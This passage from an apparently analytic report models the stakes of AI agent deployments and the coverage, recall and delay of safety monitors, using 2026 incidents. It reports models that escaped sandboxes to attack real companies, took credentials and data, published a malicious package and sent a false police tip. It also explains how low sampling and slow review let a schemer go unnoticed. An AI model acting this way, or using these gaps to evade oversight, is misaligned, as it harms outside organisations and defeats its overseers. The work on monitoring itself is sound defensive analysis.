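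| Sabotage at other AI developers | Do similar damage to another company's research | Agents that other AI companies use |
| Sabotage of government decisions | Distort the analysis or advice that officials rely on | Agents that major governments use |

Deployment A opens one pathway, and only if the engineer adopts the faulty code, while Deployment C opens up to five. The last two pathways depend on customers, and Anthropic left them out of its April assessment because it had given Mythos Preview to only a small group outside the company.

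None of the eight is itself a catastrophe, so valuing them takes an extra step. Anthropic's example of the impact it has in mind is a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. A likelihood of 1%, for example, would become 1.5%, and the expected loss would be 0.5% of the catastrophe's cost. If a developer values that cost at $10 trillion, a successful attempt would carry an expected loss of $50 billion. If only one attempt in a thousand would succeed, the stakes from this source are $50 million.

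Every number in that calculation is a guess, and some people will object to putting any price on a global catastrophe. But the calculation shows why Deployment C can have higher stakes than Deployment B even if attempts in C nearly always fail.

thezvi doubts that the eight pathways are enough. He argues that showing each of eight listed dangers to be under control says little about the unlisted ones, because the company had the list in front of it while designing its defences. He also thinks that the focus on deliberate harm misses damage that a model does incidentally while pursuing something else. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 support him on both points. They fit none of the eight pathways, and they came from a deployment that hardly anyone would have put near the top of a list of dangerous ones.

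### The evaluations that were not sealed

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can break into computers, often with capture-the-flag exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises discussed here. They used invented targets and ran on separate computers with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or its customers' data, so there seemed to be nothing the model could damage.

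Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what went wrong. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attacking computers, to measure what the models could do without them.

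Anthropic began looking through its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found that six of them, making up three incidents, had reached real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not get into its fictional target, but found a real company with nearly the same name. In four separate runs it attacked that company, and it obtained passwords and several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact.
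- Claude Mythos 5 published its malicious package, which was available to the public for about an hour. It ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into the company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The fourth incident happened in January and came to light in August, when Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model had accidentally made its target unreachable, so the exercise was impossible to complete. The model tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the test software left it no working way to stop, and it eventually broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private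 information.

The later assessment also made the earlier incidents look worse. In one of the Opus 4.7 runs, the model had downloaded data and also deleted a user's account. When researchers replayed the internal research model's run from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected the intrusions. Casar pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for roughly three months. The January incident went undetected for about seven months.

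Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but it has not published how large a sample of the rest it reviewed afterwards. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* claims that the company's monitors examined only 0.2% of the category of traffic in which all the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating occurred.

We have reason to treat this figure as unconfirmed. The commentary attributes the higher rating mainly to tests of Mythos 5 that AISI ran in late July. It describes the 0.2% category as internal Anthropic traffic, which seems unlikely to include an outside institute's tests. The figure could still be right for the evaluations with Irregular, but Anthropic has said nothing about those evaluations that confirms it.

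If the figure is right, its meaning depends on what Anthropic sampled. If it sampled 0.2% of whole runs, the chance of picking at least one of the seven runs in the four incidents would have been 1.4%. If it sampled 0.2% of individual actions, it would almost certainly have examined at least one of the nearly 1,900 actions in the Mythos 5 run. But the model published the package and used the credentials it collected within about 165 actions, and the chance of examining any of those would have been about 28%.

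### Counting the chance that containment fails

It was a mistake to judge these evaluations by what was inside them. The stakes of a contained deployment have two parts:

stakes = harm inside + (probability that containment fails × harm outside)

All the terms assume that the model attempts something harmful and that nobody is monitoring it. For the cyber evaluations, the harm inside was close to zero, so almost all the potential harm was in the second part. A developer that left out the second part would conclude that monitoring was worth almost nothing.

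Deployment A shows how much difference the second part makes. Suppose a harmful attempt there would cost $20,000 on average if the isolation holds, mostly from faulty code that gets past the engineer. Suppose also that the isolation has a 0.5% chance of failing, and that the model would then do $10 million of harm outside. The second part is then $50,000, which brings the stakes to $70,000. That is still about a hundredth of the stakes in Deployment B, but more than two thirds of it comes from the isolation failing, which the developer believes will not happen.

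The probability that containment fails is hard to estimate. Six of the 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500, but that rate is not the probability of containment failing, because most of the runs may have had no open connection or no reason to use one. Anthropic said only that Claude could have obtained internet access in the 141,006 runs, though thezvi writes as though the internet was open in all of them. Casar asked which models, dates and kinds of evaluation the total covers, but did not get a full answer.

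A developer would also do better to count how many of its supposedly sealed environments were not sealed, rather than counting runs. A wrong setting affects every run in the same environment, so a thousand runs in one badly configured environment amount to one containment failure with a thousand opportunities to exploit it. All four incidents happened in environments from the same partner. After the incidents, Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations and found various configuration mistakes that models had used, although none had led to damage outside the test environments. Such mistakes seem fairly common, even if serious harm from them is rare.

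Adding a second barrier helps if it fails for different reasons from the first. Two independent barriers that each fail 5% of the time will both fail only 0.25% of the time. If the same mistaken belief defeats both, the joint failure rate stays near 5%. Anthropic says it had largely relied on one barrier, the configuration of the environment. Claude's own judgement might have served as a second, but Anthropic wrongly believed there was no internet access and said so in Claude's instructions. Anthropic thinks a correct description might have changed how Claude behaved.

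The harm a model could do outside needs as careful an estimate as the harm inside. It is the damage this particular model could do with the access it would gain, before somebody else stopped it. Treating that harm as unlimited because the world outside is large would make the formula rate everything as dangerous, however small the probability. In these incidents the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work. Weaker models, or models with their usual safeguards, would probably have done less.

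Testing the isolation before each use may also be a cheap way to reduce the stakes. If it cuts the chance of failure in Deployment A from 0.5% to 0.05%, the stakes under the formula fall from $70,000 to $25,000, even without monitoring. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify their isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each exercise has a solution, since models given an impossible task often look for a way around it.

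### When rare losses dominate the average

In the table for Deployment B, the 1% outcome accounts for $5 million of the $7.1 million. Losses like these, where a few very large ones make up much of the total, are called heavy-tailed. Their averages are unstable and become more accurate only slowly as experience accumulates.

Suppose a developer could observe fifty attempts in Deployment B. There is a 61% chance that none of them would destroy the backups, and the average loss would then be around $2.1 million. If exactly one did, the average would be around $12 million. The developer would be very unlikely to see an average close to the true figure of $7.1 million.

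The problem is worse if there is no obvious largest loss. A common model of heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible loss and α describes how quickly large losses become rare. The average loss is αm/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. With a smallest loss of $100,000, the average is $200,000 if α is 2 and $1.1 million if α is 1.1. Four incidents are far too few to distinguish these two values of α, because the standard error of an estimate from four losses is about half of α.

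Nobody has enough incidents to say whether losses from AI agents are heavy-tailed, but the Mythos 5 package gives some reason to suspect it. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the package belonged to security companies, which were deliberately examining new software in isolated environments. If a hospital or a bank had installed it during that hour, the same action by the model could have done far more harm. Losses inside Deployment A are limited because the model can only damage a copy, so heavy tails matter there mainly if the isolation fails. In Deployment C, the largest losses are the catastrophes at the end of the eight pathways, and there are no past cases from which to estimate an average.

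A developer should therefore keep the whole table as well as the total, and check how much the total changes when the estimate for the rarest outcome changes. In Deployment B, if the chance of losing the backups is between 0.1% and 3%, the stakes could range from about $2.6 million to $17 million. Further argument is unlikely to narrow that range much. Removing the agent's access to the backups would reduce the stakes to about $2.1 million, whatever the true chance of losing them was.

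## Review after the fact

Review after the fact can reduce the expected loss from a harmful attempt without slowing the agent down. How much it helps depends on what share of the agent's activity the monitor examines (coverage), what share of the harmful activity it examines gets flagged (recall), and how quickly somebody responds. Google DeepMind proposes judging its monitoring by much the same three measures, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI (2026).

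### From a log to a researcher

Anthropic's April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview describes a review system in unusual detail. Anthropic logs every run in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and most test runs. In April, its main review system covered most of its staff's use of the model, but not training or most tests. Staff can still search unread logs later, which is how Anthropic found the break-ins that happened during its evaluations.

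Two monitors, both built on the older model Claude Opus 4.6, read the records of staff use. The output monitor reads only what the model wrote, including its reasoning. The exchange monitor also reads what the model was responding to. They sample different kinds of traffic at very different rates:

| Internal traffic | Output monitor | Exchange monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions in the most common agent programs | All outputs with written reasoning | 25% |
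| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of outputs with written reasoning | 0.2% |
| All traffic | No extra sample | A further 0.02% |

The exchange monitor also reads everything that the output monitor flags.

These rates apply to single exchanges, and an agent's run usually contains many. If harmful activity is visible in ten exchanges, a 25% sample has a 94% chance of including at least one of them, while a 0.2% sample has a 2% chance.

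Anthropic tested the output monitor on three models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, and it flagged all three. That is encouraging, but a monitor with a true recall of 37% would still flag all three 5% of the time. The researchers also hadn't trained the models to hide their efforts to undermine Anthropic, so the result is little evidence that the monitor would catch a schemer.

In a harder test, researchers told a model to play a misaligned character and reason about high-stakes actions, and the monitor flagged 72% of the synthetic reasoning samples. In some cases it missed, the model had considered a harmful action and then rejected it, so recall may be higher for actions that a model goes through with. But a real schemer might write less about its intentions than a model told to play a misaligned character.

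The exchange monitor flagged all five transcripts from an exercise in which staff staged attacks, and five of seven real transcripts that staff had picked out for recklessness or security risks. A tester from METR spent three weeks attacking the system and found one approach that the monitor almost never caught. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to exploit such weaknesses well unless somebody describes the weaknesses to them.

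Each monitor flags around 1% of ordinary traffic. The exchange monitor flagged only 0.3% when it gave verdicts without reasoning first. After Anthropic let it reason before deciding, its recall on synthetic dangerous transcripts rose from 92% to 100%. The higher recall may have justified the extra flags. Anthropic measured the two flag rates at different times, so some of the increase in flags could reflect changes in how staff used the model.

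A second stage filters out common false alarms, removing 95% of the exchange monitor's flags. Another program summarises the remaining flags and picks out the most worrying cases, and a researcher gets about 30 summaries a week. These are presumably among the roughly 50 cases a week that researchers read from both monitors combined.

If a case looks serious, someone reports it on the company's internal messaging system and staff decide how much effort to put into it. They might reverse what the model did, search for similar actions, add a safeguard or change how they train later models. Anthropic is more likely to assign people to a major problem than to a rare failure with no clear path to serious harm. This is sensible when staff are limited, but a schemer's first attempt could easily look like a rare failure. Anthropic has not tested how well its investigations work. It expects them to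 catch blatant misalignment but is less sure about subtle cases.

### The cost of human attention

Suppose the monitors examine 200,000 exchanges a week and flag 1% of them. If a researcher needs 15 minutes to review each of the 2,000 flags, reviewing them all would take 500 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than 12 people and costs $50,000 at $100 an hour. Removing 95% of the flags leaves 100, which would take 25 hours and cost $2,500. Reviewing only 30 of those would take 7.5 hours and cost $750. These volumes and prices are invented, but they show why it is impractical to send every flag to a person.

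The savings depend on the filters discarding the right cases. When Anthropic mixed the five staged attacks into a day of ordinary traffic, the second stage passed four to a researcher. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither got past the second stage, probably because Anthropic designed that stage to focus on the routes to catastrophe it had identified. Anthropic also updates the filters regularly without measuring how each change affects recall.

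For decisions about monitoring, recall should therefore mean the share of examined harmful activity that reaches somebody who can respond. If a monitor flags 72% of harmful activity and the second stage passes on 80% of that, the whole system's recall is 58%. This is a rough estimate, because Anthropic measured the two rates on different monitors and the 80% figure comes from five transcripts.

Review gets harder as traffic grows. If traffic in the example rises tenfold, 1,000 flags remain after filtering each week, but the researcher still reads 30, so the share a person sees falls from 30% to 3%. Unless the program that ranks the flags almost always puts the harmful ones near the top, the system will miss more of them even though the monitor is as good as before.

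Most flags don't involve a hostile model. Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor over about a million coding tasks and says most of the events it flagged were misunderstandings or overeagerness. Such flags are useful for fixing ordinary faults. But a reviewer who has read hundreds of them will tend to expect an innocent explanation for the next one, and a competent schemer would make sure its actions had one.

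### What changed by August

Diario TI's account of Anthropic's August *Risk Report*, which uses data up to July 15, describes much the same design. Programs still reviewed transcripts afterwards, and the monitors were still weaker than the models they monitored. Anthropic said most of its high-risk internal use happened where it had monitoring, but it did not publish a percentage.

However, there was much more evidence of gaps. Diario TI and the security commentary both report a 0.2% sampling rate for the traffic that contained the evaluation incidents, which makes the figure more credible, although both accounts are second-hand. In its October review, METR also found that human review was running days behind. METR agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards.

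In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on July 18. Anthropic didn't find the tip until September 28, 72 days later. Staff can correct a false tip, but by then any harm it was going to cause had probably happened. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which reduces the harm a model can do before a review finds it.

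### The chance of catching at least one attempt

A monitor catches an attempt if it examines the relevant activity and then flags it. The chance of this is coverage × recall, so the chance of missing the attempt is 1 − coverage × recall. If a model makes k attempts and the monitor's chance of missing each one is independent of the others, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − coverage × recall)^k

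With full coverage and 72% recall, a monitor has a 72% chance of catching a single attempt and a 98% chance of catching at least one of three. With 0.2% coverage and 90% recall, it has only about a 1% chance of catching at least one of five, even though it is the better monitor. Other combinations show which of the two quantities is worth improving:

| Coverage | Recall | Attempts | Chance of catching at least one |
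| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 72% | 1 | 72% |
| 100% | 72% | 3 | 98% |
| 10% | 90% | 5 | 38% |
| 0.2% | 90% | 5 | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 100% | 5 | 1.0% |

At 0.2% coverage, a perfect monitor would do only slightly better than one with 90% recall. With 90% recall, the model would have to make about 385 attempts before the monitor had an even chance of catching one.

The formula gives the chance of discovering that the model is dangerous, not the chance of preventing a particular harm. With full coverage and 72% recall, a model makes 1.4 attempts on average by the time the monitor first catches one. Any earlier attempts went unnoticed, and the caught one has already happened. Catching it could still be very valuable. If a company runs the same model in a hundred deployments and would expect ten attempts a month from a schemer, one confirmed catch lets it withdraw the model from all hundred.

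As with repeated audits, repetition helps detection much less if the misses are not independent. Suppose the monitor always catches 72% of the kinds of harm and never catches the other 28%. A model that repeats one kind of harm three times then has a 28% chance of escaping notice, rather than the 2% chance it would have if misses were independent.

Real monitors probably fall somewhere in between. METR found that in one incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions in one configuration and about 50% in another. A monitor with 1% recall that judged each action independently would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmful actions in a run. But whatever led the monitor to misjudge one action in that incident was probably present in the next action too.

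Anthropic thinks the gaps in its coverage act roughly like lower recall, because its models don't appear to know where the gaps are. That justifies multiplying coverage by recall. But if a whole deployment falls in a gap, its coverage is zero, however high the company's average is. A developer should therefore calculate coverage for each deployment separately.

### Will a model that attacks once attack again?

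Anthropic argues that reviewers would probably get more than one chance to catch a misaligned model. It believes that if Mythos Preview attacked at all, it would likely attack several times, because it would decide about each good opportunity more or less independently. Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that change the model or its instructions in a way that discourages later ones.

Suppose a model has n good opportunities and attacks at each with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is np(1 − p)^(n − 1), which is highest when p is 1/n, so that the model makes one attack on average. Anthropic uses this rate because it is the least favourable to its argument. The chance of exactly one attack is then (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1). For three opportunities this is 44%, and for a large number it is about 37%. The chance that the model makes either no attack or several is the remainder, about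 63%. (Anthropic's footnote has the right percentage, but the formula printed there omits "1 −" and so gives the chance of exactly one attack.)

The trouble is that this 63% includes the case in which the model never attacks. With many opportunities, the probabilities are:

| Number of attacks | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| None | 36.8% |
| One | 36.8% |
| Two or more | 26.4% |

If the model has attacked at least once, only the last two rows remain possible. The chance that it attacks again is 26.4 ÷ (36.8 + 26.4), or about 42%. So at this rate a model that attacks once will probably not attack again, and the footnote does not support the claim in the text.

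Anthropic replies that a model is unlikely to control its rate of attack so finely, citing tests in which Mythos Preview was poor at acting at a chosen low rate. If the model makes three attacks on average, the chance that it attacks again after the first rises to 84%, which is high enough for Anthropic's argument.

But a model that tunes its rate badly could also attack too seldom. If it makes 0.3 attacks on average, the chance of a repeat is only 14%. For an average of m attacks spread over many opportunities, the chance of at least one more is:

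1 − m ÷ (e^m − 1)

This passes 50% when m is about 1.26. Anthropic's claim therefore holds only for models that attack fairly often.

A better argument for the same conclusion is that the developer doesn't know the model's rate of attack, and seeing one attack is evidence that the rate is high. Suppose the average number of attacks is equally likely to be 0.3 or 3. A model with the higher average is much more likely to attack at least once, so it accounts for most of the cases in which an attack occurs. If at least one attack occurs, the chance of a second is 69%. This argument requires no assumption about how well the model controls itself, but it works only if the developer already considered high rates reasonably plausible.

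When coverage is good, repeated attacks also add only modestly to the chance of detection. With full coverage and 72% recall, a monitor catches a lone attack 72% of the time. If the model makes one attack on average, the chance of catching at least one, given that any occur, is 81%. If it makes three on average, the chance is 93%. At 0.2% coverage and 90% recall, an average of three attacks gives a chance of less than 1%, so a developer cannot rely on repeated attacks to make up for very low coverage.

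### How long a response takes

Detection delay is the time from a harmful action to a response that can limit its damage. It includes the wait before a monitor reads the record, the time the monitor takes to decide whether to alert a person, and the time that person takes to stop the agent.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this happened during internal cybersecurity tests in which the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in those tests.

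OpenAI did have other warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted the company on June 27, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. Even when an alert comes early, the detection delay keeps growing until someone acts on it.

By August OpenAI was promising continuous monitoring, which SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* covered along with its plans for stricter isolation. The company then described its expanded system on October 29, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It has four layers, and the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases:

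- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the computation inside the model. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms.
- Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
- Layer 2 is an agent that investigates what Layer 1 flags. It can read the available history and run code in an isolated environment.
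- Layer 3 handles sensitive work. It compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. This catches some of the cases the probes miss and lets the company estimate how many they miss in total. If two real cases turned up in the sample, all the unflagged traffic would probably contain about forty.

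How soon Layer 1 reads a record depends on the type of work. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs and its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1. Layer 1 checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Urgent alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, if OpenAI has switched on alerts for that kind of work.

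Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that only alerts about the most advanced training can wake someone at any hour. Alerts about other traffic reach staff only during working hours, and alerts about internal Codex use are off. OpenAI's reason is that there are too many false alarms to wake people for all of them. Staffing more hours therefore adds to the cost of human review, and a monitor with a lower flag rate could make longer hours affordable.

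Limited staff hours can add far more delay than any of the layers. If staff respond from nine to five on weekdays, they are away for 128 of the week's 168 hours. An alert at a random time would wait about 15 hours on average, and one that arrives just after five on a Friday would wait 64 hours. The average would be lower if the agents worked mostly during office hours, but companies like agents partly because they can work overnight.

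OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the agent if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would limit the delay at any hour, even if nobody is awake, but a false alarm at midnight could stop honest work until morning.

### The Hugging Face replay

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the behaviour recorded in July with the current monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given staff time to interrupt the agents well before they reached outside services, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

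The replay shows that the records contained enough evidence for an early alert, which was not obvious beforehand. But OpenAI built these monitors knowing what had happened, and it evaluates them on recorded incidents, so catching that incident is a much easier test than catching the next one. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result, and OpenAI has not published detection rates for its other tests.

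The replay also could not test whether people would have responded. OpenAI had received warnings in June and not acted on them. The July incident happened during an evaluation, and alerts from evaluations now reach staff only in working hours. A 30-hour warning would be ample if it came on a Tuesday morning, but if it came on a Friday evening, staff might not see it until after the breach, unless an automatic pause stopped the agents first.

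### The September incident

A case on September 20 provides better evidence because OpenAI did not know about it in advance. An agent in training had the task of identifying the author of a blog post. When its searches failed, it found a way to put questions to an outside chatbot, although its environment was supposed to have no internet access. Teknofilo's *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno* gives the times from OpenAI's record:

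| Time | Event | Minutes since the first outside reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9:50 | The agent gets its first outside reply | 0 |
| 10:02 | The system issues an alert of the highest priority | 12 |
| 10:05 | A person confirms that they are looking into it | 15 |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand | 164 |

The monitor did well. A person was reviewing the alert within three minutes on a Sunday only because alerts for this kind of training go out at any hour. But the run should have stopped automatically after the alert, and it didn't. Clubic's *Après un nouvel incident, OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* describes confusion among the staff, who took about two and a half hours to stop the run themselves. The agent kept sending questions for more than two hours.

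The detection delay that matters for the expected loss is 164 minutes. OpenAI's alert came after 12 minutes, so more than nine tenths of the delay followed it. A working automatic stop could have cut the delay by more than two hours, compared with a few minutes at most for a faster monitor.

The agent seems to have done little damage with its questions. If it had instead been copying customer records at 1,000 a minute, it would have copied 12,000 by the time of the alert and 164,000 by the time the run stopped. OpenAI also lost 11 days of training on its most advanced models, because it paused that training while it strengthened the isolation.

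When OpenAI reviewed its logs, it found other outside contacts that the system had rated as less serious than they were. So the 12 minutes is the delay for a case the system rated correctly, and the average delay for all outside contacts must be longer.

### When review is enough

Review after the fact can be enough on its own when the harm is reversible or builds up slowly, the monitor examines the work, and somebody acts on what it finds.

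The sealed coding assistant (Deployment A) usually meets the condition about harm, since staff can discard the copy or remove a faulty change later. A day's delay matters much more if the isolation fails, which is a reason to set alerts for signs of outside access even where a weekly review is enough for everything else.

In the research deployment (Deployment C), reviewing late is a smaller problem than missing harmful behaviour, as long as reviewers finish before the next model's training starts. Anthropic thinks its monitors would catch most kinds of harmful behaviour by a coding agent, except strategically holding back effort. Holding back on safety research is one of the main dangers in Deployment C, and a monitor with every record of the work could still mistake it for mediocre research. Staff might be better able to detect it by repeating important experiments or comparing results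 with what they expected.

It can be hard to confirm that monitoring covers all the traffic it is meant to. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks in July and August testing OpenAI's internal monitoring as it was before the expansion. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Diario TI reports that OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses they identified and is still working on one.

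A 10% gap in review does little harm if it is random. With 72% recall and three attempts, it reduces the chance of catching at least one attempt from 98% to 96%. If the gap contains all the work in which a model has a reason to attack, the chance falls to zero. Both gaps are the same size, so a developer would need to know which work was left out to tell them apart.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, which is a much better policy than the one it had in July. But OpenAI had also intended to monitor the traffic that went unreviewed from May to July. A developer can check whether its monitoring is complete by counting the logged actions in each deployment, counting those with a record of review, and investigating any difference.

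Alerts can also go unanswered when a company's own monitoring system works well. OpenAI has adapted its monitoring for some outside customers, but it does not routinely send their flagged cases to its own reviewers. The system can pause some conversations automatically, and business customers can arrange to receive alerts. A customer with a security team on call may respond within minutes, but one that sends alerts to an unread mailbox gets little benefit beyond the automatic pauses.

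For the agent that can change production systems (Deployment B), review helps with only some of the possible harms. If the agent gradually corrupts a database and the backups are good, discovering the corruption within a day may prevent most of the loss. But even the September alert would have come two minutes too late if the agent can leak the customer data in ten minutes.

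## Blocking actions before they run

A blocking monitor could stop the agent that can change production systems (Deployment B) from leaking customer data, however fast the leak, because the command that sends the data doesn't run until the monitor approves it. But harmless commands have to wait too, and the monitor will sometimes block one by mistake.

### How an action gets approved

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one blocking monitor in detail. Auto mode is a setting in which programs, rather than the user, approve what the coding agent does:

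1. The agent proposes an action and waits.
2. Fixed rules let some actions run immediately. These include reading and searching files, which changes nothing, and editing files inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later.
3. Most other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages and starting further agents, go to a classifier. It reads the proposed action along with the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions.
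4. A quick filter answers yes or no. If it has no objection, the action runs.
5. If the filter objects, a slower check reads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. The action then runs or stops.
6. If the action stops, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. After three stops in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person. If there is no one to ask, the run ends.

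Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch honest mistakes and actions that go beyond what the user wanted. It would also stop a schemer's harmful action, but only if it classified the action as harmful.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives examples from inside the company. In one, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of the company's cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic's review system had flagged two similar mass deletions by Mythos Preview only after the jobs were gone. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account.

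### Between blocking everything and reviewing later

A developer can choose to block only certain kinds of action, as auto mode does. Auto mode is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Selective blocking makes slow checks practical for actions that are rare. In April 2026, Anthropic required a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. People also reviewed most of the important code for building models and running infrastructure before it entered the company's shared codebases, but they reviewed only some research code. Code review would therefore have protected Deployment B better than Deployment C, the agent that works on the next model's training and safety tests.

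Another option is to let an agent work while a monitor follows its work, and to pause the agent if something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a monitor. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model it built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they reached the limits of their environment, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its isolated environment and posted the results publicly, as the benchmark's instructions said to.

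OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it further, and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions in a run. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that everything they missed was low in severity. By July 20, several weeks after it began restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

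These results are encouraging but hard to interpret, because OpenAI gave no counts and the model does not always misbehave in the same way when a situation is replayed. One of the misses was a command to kill every process the agent had permission to kill on one unit of the cluster. The command timed out before it did anything. A developer should rate a miss by what the action could have done, and the low rating may be fair even by that standard, since the possible damage was limited to that unit.

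Anthropic built a classifier to stop models from escaping its test environments. It ends the task rather than pausing it, and it also responds when a model unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and it added a modified version of the classifier to them. Some stayed paused until staff could review them by hand or a newer version of the classifier was ready. In its later assessment of the break-ins during its cyber evaluations, Anthropic said that the safeguards in its released products, including auto mode, would have added a layer of defence that those evaluations lacked.

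The most drastic response is to pause every copy of the model. This can make sense because the copies share the same weights, so strong evidence that one is scheming is evidence about all of them. But a single flag is not strong evidence. If 1,000 copies each take 200 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of those actions, it will raise 1,000 false flags a day. A company that paused every copy after each flag would get almost no work done, so it should have a person confirm the problem first.

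*Practical challenges of control monitoring in frontier AI deployments*, by Lindner, Griffin and colleagues at Google DeepMind and AISI, finds that the safer of these forms of monitoring tend to add more delay.

### What the checks cost

Blocking actions before they run uses computing power, delays work, stops some actions that should have been allowed, and takes up the time of the people who approve actions. A developer can often reduce one of these without reducing the others, or by increasing another, so it helps to measure each one separately.

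Suppose a task takes 200 actions, each check takes 2 seconds, and the monitor wrongly stops 0.5% of ordinary actions. The checks add 400 seconds and cause an average of one wrongful stop per task. If fixed rules let 160 of the actions through unchecked, the delay falls to 80 seconds and wrongful stops fall to one every five tasks. This assumes the false-stop rate stays at 0.5%, but it would probably rise because the remaining actions look the most dangerous.

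A seven-minute delay hardly matters if the agent is working overnight. It matters more if an engineer is waiting for the result, and it could be serious in Deployment B if the agent is trying to restore a service that customers are using.

How much a wrongful stop disrupts work depends mostly on what happens afterwards. In auto mode, the agent usually loses one step and finds another way. Under OpenAI's system, the session stays paused until the user looks at it. If that takes 20 minutes, one wrongful stop adds three times as much waiting as all 200 checks combined.

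A monitor that ends the task needs to be much more precise than one that asks the agent to try again, because one false stop ends the whole attempt. If the monitor wrongly stops 0.5% of actions, only 37% of attempts at a 200-action task would reach the end, and an agent that had to start again each time would take about 345 actions on average to finish. At a rate of 0.01%, 98% of attempts would succeed. Ending the task also suits evaluations better than production work, since a developer can usually rerun a test without much harm.

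Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions by agents its staff were using, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block, though some of those blocks were presumably correct. OpenAI says the first version of its safeguards was deliberately conservative and that it has been tuning them to interrupt less.

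The best published figures on how much computing power real-time monitoring needs come from classifiers that Anthropic runs on conversations to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The figures show how little computing power real-time checking can need. But because the classifiers target misuse, not scheming, their success rates are not evidence that a monitor would catch a schemer.

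The original version of the safety filters mentioned earlier required 23.7% more computing, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and the newer version requires about 1% more, according to Anthropic. A monitor that had to understand a long run by an agent might need more computing than one that looks for a few dangerous subjects.

### Lowering the cost with a cheap first screen

Much of that saving came from using the expensive classifier only on what a cheap first check flags, which makes the average cost of checking an action:

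average cost = first-stage cost + share passed on × second-stage cost

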